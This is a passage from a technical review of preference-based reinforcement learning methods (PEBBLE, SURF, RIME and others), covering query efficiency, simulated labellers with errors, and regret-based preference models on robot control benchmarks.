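They also plotted the learned reward against the task reward over an episode. The scales differed because of the tanh function, but the two curves rose and fell together reasonably well. This is evidence that the agents succeeded because the reward model had learned something close to the hidden formula.

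### Getting more from each label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) changes how PEBBLE trains its reward model in two ways. One is to let the model label extra pairs itself. The agent's replay buffer can supply any number of unlabelled pairs, and when the model predicts a preference with high enough probability, SURF treats the prediction as a label. The threshold is 0.99 on some tasks and 0.999 on others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.99 corresponds to a difference of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ in summed reward, or about 0.09 per step over 50 steps.

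The other change is cropping. SURF takes a labelled pair of 60-step segments, keeps a random run of 45 to 55 consecutive steps from each, and reuses the label. Both crops have the same length but can start at different points. One query therefore yields many training examples. Their labels are usually still right, but they can be wrong when the original reward sums were close, because the steps that decided the comparison may fall outside the crop.

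Park and colleagues tested SURF on three Control Suite tasks and six Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. SURF beat PEBBLE on all nine when both used the same number of queries. On Window Open with 400 queries, SURF matched soft actor-critic trained on the task reward, while PEBBLE performed much worse. On Walker-walk, each of the two changes helped on its own, and the advantage was largest at 50 and 100 queries. With camera images as input, 200 queries were enough for SURF to match an agent trained on the task reward on Walker-walk.

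Park and colleagues add that PEBBLE needed 2,500 queries on Window Open in its original paper, about six times as many as SURF's 400. This comparison is weaker than the one at 400 queries because the segments differed in length. The original PEBBLE experiments used 10-step segments on Meta-World, so 2,500 queries covered 50,000 steps of behaviour. SURF's 400 queries used 60-step segments and covered 48,000. Some of the sixfold difference may come from the longer segments, since the PEBBLE paper found that they made labels more useful.

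REED, from *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also tries to make the reward model learn from more than the labels. Its networks are also trained to predict a representation of the next state from the current state and action. The targets come from the agent's own experience, so this task needs no extra labels. A network that already captures how the body moves should need fewer comparisons to learn which movements are good. In experiments on five tasks, with budgets of 50, 100 and 500 queries on the Control Suite and 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 on Meta-World, the extra task improved the trained policies. As a control, feedback on a given task always stops at the same episode, whatever the budget, so a larger budget doesn't also mean later labels. A later version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics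 Aware Rewards* (2024), adds comparisons with SURF and two other extensions of PEBBLE, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net.

### Changing what the agent explores and what it asks

RUNE changes the reward that the agent maximises. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a bonus for states where the ensemble disagrees:

$$r_t = \text{mean}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3) + w_t \cdot \text{sd}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3)$$

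The weight $w_t$ starts small and shrinks during training. If the three networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and $w_t$ is 0.05, the bonus is about 0.012, added to a mean of 0.5. PEBBLE explores for novelty before the first label, but under RUNE the agent keeps looking for behaviour whose predicted rewards still differ between the networks. On Meta-World tasks with an errorless labeller and five runs, exploration bonuses consistently helped PEBBLE learn from less experience.

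Ordinary PEBBLE trains the reward model only to fit the preference labels, regardless of how this affects the agent. Meta-Reward-Net (Liu et al., 2022) takes that effect into account by using two nested loops. The inner loop updates the policy and the critic using the current reward model. The outer loop then adjusts the reward model based partly on how well the resulting critic fits the preference labels. This corrects a reward model that fits the labels but produces a critic that doesn't.

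*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that disagreement sampling can select pairs that are highly uncertain but useless, for example because they show behaviour the agent has since abandoned. The paper's method, QPA, instead draws its queries from the current policy's recent behaviour. It outperformed both PEBBLE and SURF by a substantial margin on all of the study's Control Suite tasks, and also did well on three Meta-World tasks (unlocking a door, opening a door and opening a drawer). If this is right, the B-Pref result on query selection needs a qualification. Uncertainty sampling beats random choice when both draw from the agent's whole history, but a better pool of candidates may matter more than either.

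### Starting with knowledge from elsewhere

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to train the reward model on a range of other tasks and then adapt it to the new one. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) takes this approach, noting that earlier work needed as many as 50,000 artificial queries on some Meta-World tasks. Its method matched soft actor-critic on every task tested except Button Press, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest query budget.

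The twentyfold saving applies only to the new task, because the earlier tasks need labels as well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PrefO2O* that ten earlier tasks need about ten thousand labels in total. When they gave the method only 100 labels for each earlier task, usually with three earlier tasks, it performed poorly.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward model and the agent a head start without using any of the labeller's answers. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random and labels them all with the lowest possible reward, zero. The reward model trains on these steps before the first query. The agent also learns from them and produces some new behaviour, so that the labeller doesn't use its first answers on random movement. The zero labels are slightly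 wrong. On Walker-walk, the true rewards of the random steps ranged from almost 0 to 0.29, and standing still earns 0.17. But the labels are close enough for the reward model to learn that random movement is bad.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on nine tasks, with five seeds. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 comparisons and did no significant harm in the rest. On three further pairs of tasks, poor behaviour from a related task worked about as well as poor behaviour from the task itself.

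Muslimani and Taylor chose PEBBLE for a later user study, remarking that it had performed comparably to the other three earlier methods in their experiments. Each of those three had been presented as an improvement on PEBBLE. The discrepancy doesn't necessarily discredit the original results. Muslimani and Taylor gave all the baselines the random data, which may have made up for some of PEBBLE's weaknesses, and they used different reward networks and some different tasks. Still, the three methods' advantage over PEBBLE isn't very robust if it disappears under another group's reasonable settings.

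### Two recent methods

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems caused by having few labels. The reward model overfits to them, and the agent then exploits its mistakes, so the critic overestimates the reward the agent will get. *STAR* limits how strongly the reward model can separate the two segments in a labelled pair, and makes the critic's estimates more conservative for actions with little support in the agent's experience. The limit on separation seems particularly relevant to errorless labels, because training on them otherwise always favours a larger gap between the segments' predicted rewards, even when the real difference is tiny.

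On Cheetah-run, the critic overestimated the true value by 32% under SURF, 25% under Meta-Reward-Net and 7% under STAR. Bai and colleagues report 34.8% higher online performance than earlier methods. That figure comes from three tasks in each suite. Because it measures performance, it can't be converted into a number of labels saved.

PrefO2O goes further and uses no labels from the new task. Wang and colleagues collected 100 human labels on each source task, such as standing and running for the walker, and trained a network to represent people's preferences independently of the task. On the new task (here, walking), the method matches each pair of segments to similar pairs from the source tasks and reuses their labels. It gives less weight to a reused label when the matches disagree or when the new pair looks unlike the source pairs. The agent then trains with PEBBLE.

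Wang and colleagues use errorless labels mainly in a baseline, PEBBLE trained on labels from the task reward, which they treat as an upper bound. They found that PrefO2O matched or exceeded this baseline on five Meta-World tasks, Walker-walk and two tasks from another robot-arm suite, with five seeds. They attribute this partly to PrefO2O's head start, since the baseline has to learn its reward from scratch. That is plausible, but they don't give the baseline's query budget. PEBBLE with 100 errorless labels is a much weaker baseline than PEBBLE with 10,000, so it's hard to tell how much PrefO2O's borrowed labels help.

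### Different budgets on the same tasks

The studies share two suites, a base algorithm and often the same code, which makes their results look easier to compare than they are. The settings of four of them differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | Control Suite tasks and queries | Meta-World tasks and queries | Steps per segment | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Walker-walk, Cheetah-run, Quadruped-walk: 400 to 1,400 | Six tasks: 2,500 to 50,000 | 50 (Control Suite), 10 (Meta-World) | 10 |
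| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk: 500 to 2,000 | Button Press, Sweep Into: 10,000 to 20,000 | 50 (Control Suite), 25 (Meta-World) | 10 |
| Park and colleagues, SURF | Walker-walk, Cheetah-run, Quadruped-walk: 100 or 1,000 | Six tasks: 400 to 10,000 | 60, cropped to 45–55 | 5 |
| Muslimani and Taylor, SDP | Four tasks, with a separate budget for each | Five tasks, with a separate budget for each | 50 | 5 |

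Sweep Into shows most clearly that a smaller query budget isn't necessarily progress, because the segments in each query can be longer. The largest budget was 50,000 queries in the PEBBLE paper, 20,000 in B-Pref and 10,000 in the first REED paper. But PEBBLE's 50,000 pairs of 10-step segments and B-Pref's 20,000 pairs of 25-step segments both contain a million steps, so the labeller saw the same amount of behaviour even though the number of queries fell by 60%.

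Smaller budgets also favour different methods. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE on Walker-walk was largest with 50 or 100 queries, where PEBBLE had too few labels. With enough queries, PEBBLE already matches an agent trained on the task reward, leaving little room for improvement. A new method will therefore look best at a budget just large enough for it to succeed but too small for PEBBLE. Such a budget is a legitimate choice because these methods are meant to reduce the number of labels needed, but testing one budget per task doesn't show how the methods compare at others. The results at several budgets in B-Pref, SURF and REED are more informative.

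QPA beat SURF in one study and SURF beat PEBBLE in another, but it isn't safe to conclude that QPA would beat PEBBLE, because the studies used different tasks, budgets and baseline settings. Comparisons are reliable only within a single study, between methods given the same number of labels.

### Clean labels and answerable questions

Using an errorless labeller controls the experiment well within one study. Every method gets its answers from the same labeller, so a difference in scores must come from how the methods choose queries, use the answers or train the agent (or from luck, with only five runs). This is the right design for studying how to learn from a small number of clean labels.

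Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of every algorithm separately for each B-Pref task. SURF's confidence threshold also varies by task, and Muslimani and Taylor chose the final layer of their reward networks by comparing final performance. Someone with a real preference problem would have no task reward to tune against and would need new labels for each trial run. Published query budgets include only the queries in the final runs.

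A more basic limitation is that the design can't show whether a person could answer the queries. The errorless labeller can always rank two walkers whose lean differs by only 5 degrees. Disagreement and entropy sampling may make such queries more common, because they select pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. B-Pref provides some direct evidence of this, since the uncertainty-based rules led to more ties than the other rules did when the labeller could declare a tie between segments with similar total reward. Those rules still produced the best agents, so close comparisons are evidently informative when the answers are reliable. A person watching two nearly identical clips might be guessing, and a method that asks mostly about such clips would then lose some of its advantage.

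The PEBBLE paper shows that people can teach an agent with few queries when the goal is easy to see. Lee and colleagues answered the queries themselves, and taught a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200 queries, the walker to use both legs with another 200, and the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50. But they knew exactly what they wanted, and the difference between a backflip and no backflip is much larger than a 5-degree difference in lean.

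## Experiments with simulated labellers that make mistakes

B-Pref uses a program called SimTeacher to simulate one errorless labeller and five imperfect ones. SimTeacher can add random errors, ties, skipped queries and a short memory. Most later work on wrong labels has used only the random errors.

### How SimTeacher answers a query

SimTeacher receives two segments of $H$ steps each and works through four steps in order.

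1. If both segments' summed rewards are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it returns a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, and prefers the first segment with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

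4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses that preference.

Step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model with the rationality constant $\beta$ and a new factor, $\gamma$, which gives less weight to the early part of a clip to imitate a viewer who mostly remembers the end. The agent's discount factor, also written $\gamma$, is separate and gives less weight to later rewards. The skip and tie tests use unweighted sums of the rewards.

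Lee and colleagues call the error-free labeller Oracle. Each of the other five differs from Oracle in one setting, so that any effect on the agent can be attributed to that setting.

| Labeller | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | Skip threshold | Tie threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
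| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Myopic | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix lists $\epsilon = 0$ for the Mistake labeller, but the main text lists 0.1. The appendix value must be a misprint, because with $\epsilon = 0$ Mistake would be the same as Oracle, and the two gave different results.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Myopic labeller puts about 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment, or the final quarter of a second for the walker. This short memory can bring the labels closer to what a person would choose, although the benchmark counts it as a flaw. In the earlier window-opening example, the errorless labeller preferred the clip of the stalled arm (160) to the clip of the arm that opened the window (95). The Myopic labeller scores the two clips almost equally, at about 59 each, and one more step with the window open would put the successful arm ahead.

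The skip and tie thresholds can't be fixed numbers, because rewards differ in size from task to task. B-Pref sets them from the agent's own performance:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. For a walker with a return of 800, an average 50-step segment earns $(50/1000) \times 800 = 40$, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 4. Equal then calls any two clips a tie if their sums are less than 4 apart, which covers most pairs of competent walks. Skip discards a pair only if both clips earn less than 4. Standing still for 50 steps earns 8.3, so Skip mostly removes pairs in which both walkers are on the floor.

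The threshold rises with the agent's return, so the labeller treats larger differences as ties when an agent learns faster. Two methods tested with Equal therefore don't get quite the same labeller.

### The same β means different amounts of noise

Stoc makes most of its errors on close comparisons, while Mistake gets any comparison wrong 10% of the time. If one walker walks perfectly for 50 steps and another stands still, their sums are 50 and 8.3, and Stoc practically never gets the pair wrong. For the two good walks that differ only in a lean of 5 or 10 degrees, the sums are 49.98 and 49.91, and Stoc is right only 52% of the time.

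How often Stoc errs depends on the units of the task reward. On the Control Suite, 50 steps can earn at most 50, so a lead of 4% of the maximum is 2 points. With $\beta = 1$ the probability of a correct label is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

With Meta-World's V2 rewards, 25 steps can earn at most 250, so the same 4% lead is 10 points and the probability of a correct label is above 99.99%. The same $\beta$ therefore gives a labeller that errs on about one in eight such pairs in the Control Suite but almost never in Meta-World. It would err even less often with the V1 rewards, which can exceed 1,000 per step. Matching the Control Suite's error rate on V2 would require lowering $\beta$ to 0.2.

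A good result with Stoc on a Meta-World task may thus mean only that the labeller made hardly any mistakes. When scores are small, the labeller can instead make many. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted SimTeacher to users who label single clips as good or bad, on locomotion tasks outside the two suites. A clip counts as good if its score, which runs from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, even a clip with a perfect score gets the correct label only 62% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$. Kim and colleagues picked one of the five B-Pref error types at random for each label, whereas B-Pref tests them one at a time. Their two noise levels altered 16% and 28% of the labels.

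### Wrong labels hurt, but ties can help

In B-Pref's experiments, PEBBLE and PrefPPO did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, which never give a wrong preference, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which amounts to assuming, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10% of answers are random. It barely helped on Walker-walk with 500 queries.

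On Quadruped-walk, Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle did, even though Oracle always answers correctly. Ties carry information, because when two clips are almost equal, pulling their predicted rewards together is closer to the truth than pushing them apart. Skip's advantage is harder to explain, though skipping does mean that the reward model isn't trained to rank two kinds of failure.

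*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same pattern for PEBBLE, whose average return on Quadruped-walk was 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. But Meta-Reward-Net, the method with two nested training loops, did no better with Equal or Skip than with Oracle (its returns were 683, 667 and 653, in the same order). Each average comes from five runs that differed widely, so the benefit is plausible for PEBBLE and uncertain for other methods.

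### Filtering out suspect labels

RIME extends PEBBLE to handle labellers that make random errors. Cheng and colleagues focused on the Mistake labeller because it had reduced performance so much in B-Pref, and they expected a solution to the hardest case to adapt easily to simpler ones.

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A label that the reward model still fits very badly is therefore suspect, and RIME needs a cutoff for "very badly". Suppose that the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong answer at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label must have a loss of at least

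$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho = 0.1$, for example, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35.

In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME takes $\rho$ to be the largest loss among the labels that it used in its last update. It then adds some tolerance:

$$\text{cutoff} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + b \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $b$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. (Strictly, RIME measures a KL divergence, which equals the loss when the label is a clear preference.) RIME allows this tolerance because the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and even a correct label on an unfamiliar clip can have a high loss.

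With $\rho = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and, say, $s = 1$, the cutoff is 3.35, so RIME keeps a label if the reward model gives it a probability above about 3.5%. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label before training on it. It leaves out any label in between. RIME stores all the original labels and filters them again later, so a wrongly rejected label can return.

RIME filters labels using the same reward model that it trains on them, and at the start of training that model can't yet identify wrong labels. RIME therefore trains the model during the exploration phase to predict the novelty reward, which also smooths the transition from exploring to learning the task. PEBBLE discards its critic at this transition, and its agent's performance drops sharply, especially with noisy labels.

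Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE on six tasks, with ten seeds each and five rates of randomly flipped labels, up to 30%. Averaged over the rates, RIME reached 86% success on Button Press, against 50% for PEBBLE. It reached 52% against 19% on Sweep Into, and 42% against 26% on Hammer. RIME's average return was 838 against PEBBLE's 692 on Walker-walk, and 416 against 209 on Quadruped-walk. RIME showed no gain on Cheetah-run (602 against 605).

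The other three methods in the comparison, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, had each beaten PEBBLE in their own experiments with errorless labels. When labels were flipped at random, the simplest kind of error, all three scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks. SURF suffered most on the walker, with an average return of only 211. Its reward model labels extra pairs itself, so it probably multiplies any errors it has learned.

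Even with the filter, wrong labels lower returns and increase the number of queries needed. In the main experiments, every method got at least twice as many queries at error rates of 20% and above, and four times as many on Hammer at 30% (80,000 instead of 20,000). With 500 queries on Walker-walk, RIME's return was 909 at 10% errors, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the queries at 30% raised it to 741. Some loss is unavoidable because the margin of correct labels over wrong ones shrinks as random errors increase. Out of 100 labels, that margin is 40 at a 30% error rate and 20 at 40%.

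RIME's parts depend on each other. On Walker-walk with 10% errors, the filter without the warm start scored 688, slightly below plain PEBBLE's 749, although these averages come from five runs and the difference may be due to chance. Adaptive denoising training uses a simpler rule, dropping a share of the labels with the highest loss, up to a set maximum. On Button Press with 30% errors, it reached 74% success, compared with 80% for RIME and 22% for PEBBLE. But the maximum was set to 30%, the true error rate, which a real user wouldn't know.

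Among newer approaches, *PrefMoE* trains several reward models and weights them differently for each trajectory, so that a single model doesn't have to average conflicting labels.

### Errors that depend on the clips

People are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate on every pair. Li and colleagues therefore built labellers whose errors depend on what the clips contain, and tested RIME with them. They used RIME's code, its six tasks and its larger query budgets, and corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, with five runs for each condition. Their main error types were:

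- **Similar clips.** The labeller errs more often the closer two segments are. One version measures the distance between the raw states and actions. Another first compresses each segment with a neural network and measures the distance between the compressed versions.
- **Large differences in effort.** The chance of an error depends on how much the sizes of the joint torques differ between the clips. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and are hard to judge. On Meta-World, the movement of the hand replaces the torques.
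- **Small margins.** The program ranks the pairs by how close their summed rewards are *according to the learner's current reward model*, and flips the closest ones.
- **Hybrids.** These combine small margins with either similarity or effort.

The table gives RIME's average returns at the two highest error rates. The last row combines raw similarity with small margins.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker 30% | Walker 40% | Cheetah 30% | Cheetah 40% | Quadruped 30% | Quadruped 40% |
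|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 120 | 473 | 309 | 313 | 102 |
| Similar clips (raw distance) | 517 | 360 | 381 | 270 | 214 | 89 |
| Different torques | 625 | 271 | 440 | 114 | 216 | 107 |
| Small margins | 498 | 113 | 182 | 2 | 195 | 120 |
| Similar clips and small margins | 369 | 170 | 295 | 0 | 156 | 91 |

On Cheetah-run, which the paper calls HalfCheetah, the agent still runs with 40% random errors, though not well, and scores 308.5. With the same number of errors on small margins, it scores 2.2 and learns essentially nothing.

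The likely reason is how RIME's filter works. If the reward model predicts nearly equal sums for two clips, it gives each answer a probability of about 50%, and either label has a loss of about 0.69, far below the cutoff of 3.35 in the example above. The filter is designed to catch labels that contradict a confident prediction, and these errors all occur where the model's prediction is not confident.

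Walker-walk fits this explanation less well. The same errors should get past the filter there too, but at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, RIME did better with small-margin errors than with random ones. Across all eight structured error types and four error rates, RIME's return was lower than with random errors in 30 of 32 cases on Cheetah-run, 24 on Quadruped-walk and 11 on Walker-walk.

On Quadruped, every agent in the last two columns scored less than the 500 it would have earned by standing still, so the results at these error rates show only how badly each agent failed.

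Errors on similar clips may do little harm because the clips have similar rewards. If both clips also pass through nearly the same states, a wrong label's opposite pushes on the two predicted sums largely cancel. This fits the walker, where RIME scored 360 with 40% similarity errors against 120 with random ones. It doesn't hold in general, though. On Hammer, with only 10% errors, the return was 1,378 with similarity errors and 4,058 with random ones. (These returns are so much larger because Meta-World pays up to 10 per step.)

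Errors tied to the hand's movement were often *easier* on Meta-World. On Sweep Into with 30% errors, RIME's return was 3,897 with movement errors and 1,718 with random ones, and on Button Press with 40% errors the figures were 2,907 and 1,238. Li and colleagues suggest that a filter can more easily recognise errors that share an obvious feature, and that more of them make the pattern clearer. On the three Meta-World tasks as a whole, structured errors still gave lower returns than random ones in 49 of 60 cases. (The paper's own tally comes to 47, but two of its counts don't match its table of returns.)

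The study also includes an adversarial labeller built to defeat RIME. It has access to the true labels and puts its errors where the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer, which makes them hardest for RIME's filter to detect. It worked on Button Press at all four error rates. On Walker-walk it consistently did less damage than random flipping, with returns of 898 against 848 at 10% errors and 550 against 363 at 30%. The designers of an error model couldn't reliably predict how much damage it would do, even with full knowledge of the filter and the true labels.

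### How the ranking changes

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. These are the average returns with 40% of labels wrong:

| Method | Cheetah-run, random errors | Cheetah-run, small-margin errors | Button Press, random errors | Button Press, small-margin errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 309 | 2 | 1,238 | 68 |
| PEBBLE | 234 | 188 | 237 | 293 |
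| RUNE | 296 | 211 | 184 | 259 |
| SURF | 71 | 171 | 156 | 345 |

On both tasks, RIME ranked first with random errors and last with small-margin errors. With random errors, its lead over RUNE on Cheetah-run was too small to matter with five runs, but on Button Press it beat the next method by a factor of five. The other three methods all found small-margin errors slightly easier than random ones on Button Press, so the difficulty of an error type depends partly on the method. Similarly, on Cheetah-run, errors that combined similarity and small margins hurt RIME more than random errors did at all four error rates, but hurt PEBBLE less at all four.

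This gives reason to doubt that a method that works with the hardest errors will also work with easier ones. Errors don't fall on a single scale of difficulty, so testing a method only on the hardest ones is not enough.

Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk, but they don't define "consistently". If the best method is simply the one with the highest average return, RIME was not the best in 26 of 32 conditions on Cheetah-run (81%), 16 on Walker-walk (50%) and 9 on Quadruped-walk (28%). RIME does less badly by this measure, and it is the best of the four methods on Quadruped-walk, at least in the conditions where any method learned to walk.

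The ranking of methods can also differ between studies that use the same type of error. With 30% random errors and 1,000 queries on Walker-walk, Cheng and colleagues report returns of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. For the same task, error type and budget, Li and colleagues report 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. RIME scored lower than PEBBLE in the second study, although it was designed for this kind of error. The two papers' Quadruped results at the same error rate agree closely (301 and 313 for RIME), so a general fault in the rerun seems unlikely. Five runs per method may be too few to rank the methods reliably on Walker-walk.

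The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, for two reasons. First, the small-margin labeller flips the labels of the pairs that the learner's own reward model scores most closely, so RIME and PEBBLE, which have different reward models, received errors on different pairs even at the same error rate. Second, for the hybrid of effort and small margins, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and kept what they call the optimum for each task and error rate. If "optimum" means the most damaging, which seems likely, this choice exaggerates how hard this error type is, partly by picking out unlucky runs. But PEBBLE did worse with the hybrid than with random errors in 11 of 12 cases on the Control Suite, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

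Knowing the type of error helps a lot. In an experiment on Walker-walk with similarity errors, Li and colleagues gave less weight to the labels on the most similar pairs. When they also knew the error rate, this always beat plain RIME. When they didn't know the rate, training only on the least suspect half of the labels helped if 30% or 40% were wrong. But they had written the error rule themselves, and with a real labeller, someone would first have to find out where the errors fall.

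### Difficulty is not realism

Random flips are a convenient test because they apply a single error probability to every pair. They also suit a filter like RIME's, since many of the wrong labels fall on obvious comparisons, where a partly trained reward model can already detect them. People rarely make mistakes on such comparisons, for example when one walker is striding and another is lying on the floor. Results with random flips therefore show how well a method handles accidental key presses, but they are weak evidence of how it handles a labeller who struggles with close comparisons.

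Structured errors can lower an agent's return without resembling human errors. The small-margin labeller, which stopped RIME from learning on Cheetah-run, depends on a reward model's predictions, which human labellers can't see. Early in training those predictions are poor, so the model can give two clips equal scores when any viewer could tell them apart. A person might plausibly follow the study's raw-similarity rule, which was among the mildest on Walker-walk and among the harshest on Hammer. Li and colleagues found some support for this rule in the errors of vision-language models, but they leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make such errors. Cheng and colleagues also concede that B-Pref's errors may differ from people's.

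At least one result suggests that human disagreement with a task reward isn't just guessing. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, random errors removed much of the new method's advantage on offline Quadruped tasks as the error rate neared 50%, the point at which labels contain no information. The paper also examined human labels for two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, and these contradicted the task reward 55% and 60% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the higher rates suggest that people were judging the clips by something other than the task reward. No setting of SimTeacher models this other criterion.

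## What a label formula assumes about the person it replaces

One candidate for that other criterion is *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. A labeller based on regret assumes that a person prefers the clip with the better decisions. All of SimTeacher's labellers instead start from summed reward, which much of this literature calls *partial return*, and so assume that a person prefers the clip in which more good things happen.

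### Two clips that the formulas rank differently

Regret depends on two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate. $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward that an optimal agent can expect from state $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and behaves optimally after that. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

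The best action has an advantage of zero. Any worse action has a negative advantage, equal to the reward it gives up. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the regret formula puts the advantage where the Bradley-Terry model had the reward:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t A^*(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

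Suppose a robot moves along a line, one metre per step, and the reward for each step is minus its distance from a goal after the move. In clip A, the robot starts 1 metre from the goal and moves away from it. In clip B, it starts 8 metres away and moves toward it.

| Step | A: distance | A: reward | A: advantage | B: distance | B: reward | B: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | −2 | −3 | 8 to 7 | −7 | 0 |
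| 2 | 2 to 3 | −3 | −5 | 7 to 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | −4 | −7 | 6 to 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Sum | | −9 | −15 | | −18 | 0 |

The first advantage in clip A is −3 because the robot could have reached the goal at once, for a reward of 0. Instead it moves away and gets −2, and even if it turns round immediately it will get another −1 on the way back. Summed reward favours A by 9 points because A's robot began closer to the goal, while regret favours B by 15 points because B's robot made no mistakes.

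If the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, each step's advantage is its reward plus the change in $V^*$. Over a segment the intermediate values cancel, and without discounting this leaves

$$\sum_t A^* = \sum_t r + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

For clip A that is $-9 - 6 - 0 = -15$. The two formulas therefore agree on segments that share their start and end states. They also agree on whole episodes of fixed length from the same start, since no reward follows the end. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for preferences over whole trajectories to reduce the trouble a wrong formula causes. B-Pref takes short segments from anywhere in an episode, so their starting values can differ a lot.

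The window-opening clips from the Meta-World section are an example. Summed reward ranked the arm that stalled with the window half open (160) above the arm that opened it (95). In a long episode, each stalled step earns 6.4 and uses up a step that could later have earned 10, a loss of 3.6. Over 25 steps, the regret is 90. If the arm that opened the window moved about as fast as it could, its regret is near zero, so labeling by regret reverses the preference.

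Switching to regret doesn't fix flaws in the reward, though. Suppose an arm has opened the window and is resting with its hand back where it started. It earns a reward of 1 per step, so its regret is 9 per step, or 225 over the clip, and a regret labeller still ranks it below the stalled arm.

On the Control Suite, the choice of formula probably matters less once the agent can walk. A walker in mid-stride begins and ends a clip in states of similar value, so the two formulas give nearly the same ranking. The rankings can differ when the walker falls or gets up. A walker that stands still for 50 steps collects a reward of 8.3, which may be more than one collects if it starts on the floor and spends the clip getting up. But the standing walker collects about 42 points less than it could have, while one that gets up quickly may lose almost nothing.

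### Which formula fits people better

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected human preferences in a task with deterministic dynamics and compared how well the two formulas fitted them. Regret fitted better. According to a later summary in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it also led to learned rewards closer to what people wanted.

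The 2022 paper also tests the formulas without people, on 100 randomly generated tasks. Each formula was used both to label data and to learn from those labels, and regret did better there too, possibly because its labels carry more information about what to do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by several of the same researchers, gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step. Two segments are each two steps long, so both sum to −2 and the partial-return formula gives them an equal chance of being preferred. The regret formula gives one a higher chance, and the paper suggests that most readers would prefer it too.

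None of this evidence comes from the Control Suite or Meta-World. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) says that earlier regret-based algorithms had been tried in simplistic grid worlds. On a small grid, a person can see the shortest route and notice when an agent leaves it. It's much harder to see how far a two-legged walker is from its best gait, so the advantage of regret may shrink on such tasks. The advantage could grow on Meta-World, where a viewer can easily tell whether an arm is making progress.

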